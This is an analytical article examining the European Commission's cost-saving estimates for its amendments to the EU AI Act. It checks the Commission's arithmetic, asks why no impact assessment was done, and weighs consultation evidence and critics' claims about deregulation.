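There is little evidence. The Commission estimated that its draft would save €297.2 to €433.2 million a year, but most of that came from delaying the high-risk rules and from removing a duty that the final law kept. The effect on protection is even less clear, because the Commission did no impact assessment and most of the rules had not yet started to apply.

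### How the Commission calculated the savings

In the working document that accompanied its proposal, the European Commission added up five savings. It counted all of them as recurring every year.

| Measure in the draft | Calculation | Yearly saving | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million | Same relief |
| Later start for the high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Delay, but with fixed dates |
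| No duty on companies to ensure AI literacy | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Softer duty |
| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Registration on a shorter form |
| AI Office supervises instead of national authorities | 62 fewer posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million, for public authorities | Same move, with more exceptions |

The Commission did not estimate the monetary effect of the other measures, such as the sandboxes, because it had no reliable cost data. For example, it expected about 7,000 more companies to benefit from simplified quality management, but its total does not include that benefit.

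AI literacy is the largest item, making up three quarters of the lower total and half of the upper one. The number of companies comes from Eurostat, but the €1,000 is little more than a guess. The Commission had surveyed members of the AI Pact, companies that promised to follow parts of the Act early. Judging by the percentages, 36 of them answered the question about literacy costs. Thirteen put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and three put it above €100,000.

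The Commission settled on a much lower average of €1,000 per company because large companies were overrepresented and many firms would train their staff anyway. Both are good reasons for a lower figure, but they don't show that it should be €1,000. At €300 per company, the saving would be €67 million.

### Checking the arithmetic

The figure for small mid-caps seems to contain a mistake. The Commission started with 38,000 companies and cited a Eurostat figure that 41% of large companies use AI. It then assumed that a third of the users also develop AI and that the Act's requirements affect 10% of those. That gives:

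38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.10 ≈ 519 companies

The Commission estimated that 1,250 companies would save money, but it probably forgot to multiply by 41%. The calculation gives 1,267 companies without that step and 519 with it. If 519 companies each save €2,000 a year, the total saving is about €1 million a year instead of €2.5 million.

The 34% in the second row is the extra cost of complying without harmonised standards. It also comes from the AI Pact survey, where 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and 40% gave no figure. The Commission did not show how it averaged these answers, but one way to get 34% is to use 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the next two, and zero for those who gave no figure.

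Leaving out the companies that gave no figure would raise the average to 57% and the saving to €113–340 million, so the Commission may have underestimated this saving. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 or 30 companies, which is a weak basis for either estimate.

Calling this saving recurring is also misleading. A delay saves the extra cost only while standards are missing, and under the final law all the high-risk rules will apply by August 2028. The Commission nevertheless counted the full amount for three years when it calculated the total savings from its digital package up to 2029.

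### How much of the estimate still applies?

Without the literacy and registration items, the estimate falls to between €74 and €210 million a year, and more than 90% of that comes from the delay. The estimated savings for businesses from all the other amendments fall from about €225 million to €2.5 million, or to €1 million when the number of companies is corrected.

That judgment is probably too harsh on the final law. In the AI Pact survey, 54% of respondents said that uncertainty about what the literacy duty required had added to their costs. The softer duty should reduce some of those costs, though we can't tell from the survey by how much. The shorter registration form might save about €30,000 more.

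Public authorities may not save any money. The Commission assumed that 117 national posts would cost about €7 million a year, but it budgeted €7.7 million for the AI Office's new work in 2027.

The Commission's range covers only its draft, not the final law. The European Parliament and Council of the EU added measures that the Commission had never priced, and the law's recitals contain no new total. Moving machinery out of the Act's direct scope may save manufacturers money, while the new ban on sexual deepfakes and the more detailed duty to help customers will cost some providers money.

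Some larger figures in circulation are even less suitable:

- Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from relief for smaller companies, including simpler documentation. This is presumably the sum of the first and third rows of the table, in which case 99% of it came from the literacy duty.
- The German AI Association cited savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 in its position paper on the AI omnibus. That figure covers both digital omnibuses, and the largest yearly saving in it is €820 million from changes to cookie banners.
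- The European Commission's *Digital package* mentions up to €150 billion a year, but that would come from digital "business wallets", a separate proposal, and only if every company used one.

### Why was there no impact assessment?

An impact assessment compares ways of solving a problem, including doing nothing, and estimates the costs and benefits of each. The Commission called the amendments technical and argued in its explanatory memorandum that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

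The final law is good evidence against this. Lawmakers could require companies to ensure AI literacy, require them to support it, or leave it to governments, and each of the three texts takes a different option. For registration, they could ask for nine fields, seven or none. The Commission could have compared the €148,500 that companies would save without registration with what authorities would lose if they could no longer find exempt systems.

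While both bills were still under negotiation, the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objected in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) that they made substantive changes without a comprehensive assessment. It was especially worried about changes that could weaken fundamental rights, and thought the lack of such an assessment left the proposals open to legal challenge. It also called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, since other effects could outweigh the savings.

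The Commission's estimate is one-sided. It includes the €1,000 a company would save on AI literacy, but not the harm to customers, such as when a badly trained clerk refuses someone a loan because of an AI error. That harm might be small, but the Commission did not try to estimate it.

Lack of time would have been a better reason for skipping a full assessment, but only for the delay. A full assessment might have made it impossible to change the high-risk dates before August 2026, but the Commission could have proposed the delay alone and assessed the other changes afterwards.

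The European Commission argued that the draft would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it left the regulated systems and the main requirements unchanged. The Commission conceded in its working document that the delay could postpone some benefits for fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate.

The argument does not work for the final law, because the final law contains two changes that were not in the draft and that the Commission's analysis therefore did not cover. The narrower definition of a safety component may take some AI out of the high-risk class, while the new bans protect people whom the 2024 text did not specifically cover.

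### What can the consultations show?

The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, but that total overstates how much it learned about the AI Act, because two of the consultations were about cybersecurity and data. The one on AI received 230 replies to its questionnaire, 90 of them from companies.

The autumn call for evidence covered both omnibuses. Business associations and companies sent 63% of the 513 responses, NGOs 9%, trade unions 2% and consumer organisations less than 2%. About a quarter came from Belgium, probably because many lobby groups have offices in Brussels.

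The panel of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) received 106 responses, 72% of them from Greece, Poland and Spain. Of the 94 respondents that gave their size, three had more than 750 employees and so were not SMEs.

None of these groups was a random sample. Companies that have trouble with a law are more likely to respond, so nobody can use the responses to calculate how many EU companies struggle with the Act or how much compliance costs on average. The few SME panel members who estimated their total compliance cost gave figures from €150 to €50,000. Many respondents were also predicting costs rather than reporting them, because most of the rules had not yet started to apply. The Commission acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs".

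Consultations are better at showing what kinds of problems companies have. In all of these consultations, companies complained that they did not know which rules applied to them and that standards and guidance were missing. Their agreement is fairly convincing because they differed so much in size and location.

But the evidence mostly supports the delay and better guidance, rather than changes to the duties. When asked what would help most, a third of the SME panel chose templates and toolkits, 27% chose a contact point for free advice and 23% chose staff training. In the AI Pact survey, 72% thought a single website with all the guidance would be the most helpful measure. The Commission could provide all of this without amending the Act, and it has since opened such a website.

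The evidence for changing particular duties is more mixed. Businesses complained about having to register exempt systems and about the vague AI literacy duty. But in the call for evidence, respondents from all groups wanted targeted changes rather than a major overhaul of the Act, and NGOs, citizens and trade unions warned against lowering protection.

### Deregulation, too little relief, or cosmetic change?

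*Background doc Digital Omnibus*, a February 2026 overview from the Italian think tank I-Com, found that many critics of the proposals feared for fundamental rights, while others thought the proposals simplified too little.

#### Is it deregulation?

Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the Parliament's internal market committee, distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves. Letting a hospital reuse parts of its data protection assessment is administrative simplification. Lowering the standard for staff knowledge of AI changes a safeguard, because a company can now lawfully do less.

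Civil society groups had a strong case against the draft, but lawmakers reversed or narrowed its changes to AI literacy, registration and sensitive data, and added the new bans. "Deregulation" is therefore too strong a word for the final law as a whole.

The critics are still partly right. People whom a hiring or credit system treats unfairly must wait another 16 months for the high-risk protections, and a provider that sells its system before then can keep selling the same design afterwards. The effect on machinery and other products depends on rules that the Commission has not written. If it writes them well, protection could stay about the same, but nobody can check that yet.

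#### Is the relief too small?

The figures support industry groups' case for more relief, if they mean relief other than the delay. The German AI Association welcomed the draft as a necessary step but wanted further legislation, and the final law gives companies less relief on AI literacy and registration than the draft did.

However, by the Commission's own estimates, there was little to save. In 2021 it estimated that the provider of a high-risk system would pay at most €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It expected only 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk, and put the maximum for all providers together at €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. If these estimates are right, even abolishing the high-risk rules would do little for European competitiveness. Many companies believe the estimates are much too low, which would strengthen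 the case for further relief, but industry needs better evidence of this than a survey of 44 companies.

Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026) argues that the two bills will not be enough to make Europe's digital services competitive. That seems right for the AI bill, since a start-up that saves €2,000 on documentation still has to find customers, investors and computing power.

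#### Is it cosmetic?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only given itself more time.

This is mostly true of the rules Raposo cares about. When the high-risk rules start in December 2027, a provider of CV-sorting software will face much the same requirements as under the 2024 text.

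Raposo's criticism is much less true of the other amendments. Moving machinery to another law, banning a class of AI systems and giving the AI Office power to search a company's premises are real changes. The criticism also conflicts with the claim that the law dismantles the Act. If the main high-risk requirements have hardly changed, the law cannot have removed much of the protection they were meant to provide, although people will get that protection later.

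### The fitness check

The Commission is also running a "Digital Fitness Check" to examine how the EU's digital laws work in combination and whether their cumulative effect harms European companies. A maker of medical software, for example, may have to follow the AI Act, the GDPR, medical device law and cybersecurity rules, each with its own definitions and authorities.

The Commission launched the review alongside the omnibus in November 2025, with a public consultation. It planned to map how the rules affect strategic industries, then look more closely at overlapping definitions and systems of supervision. Any further amendments are to come in the second half of its term, from about mid-2027. The AI Act could therefore change again around the time the high-risk rules start to apply.

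Doing the review first would have made more sense. The Commission amended the Act before measuring the combined burden, and lawmakers have now changed some of the rules it is reviewing. The review can still improve on the 2025 estimate if the Commission collects actual costs from a representative sample of companies and examines what people lose when a duty is removed.

A separate evaluation of the AI Act is due in 2029. By then, providers of hiring and credit systems will have followed the high-risk rules for at least a year, and the Commission can ask them what compliance has cost.
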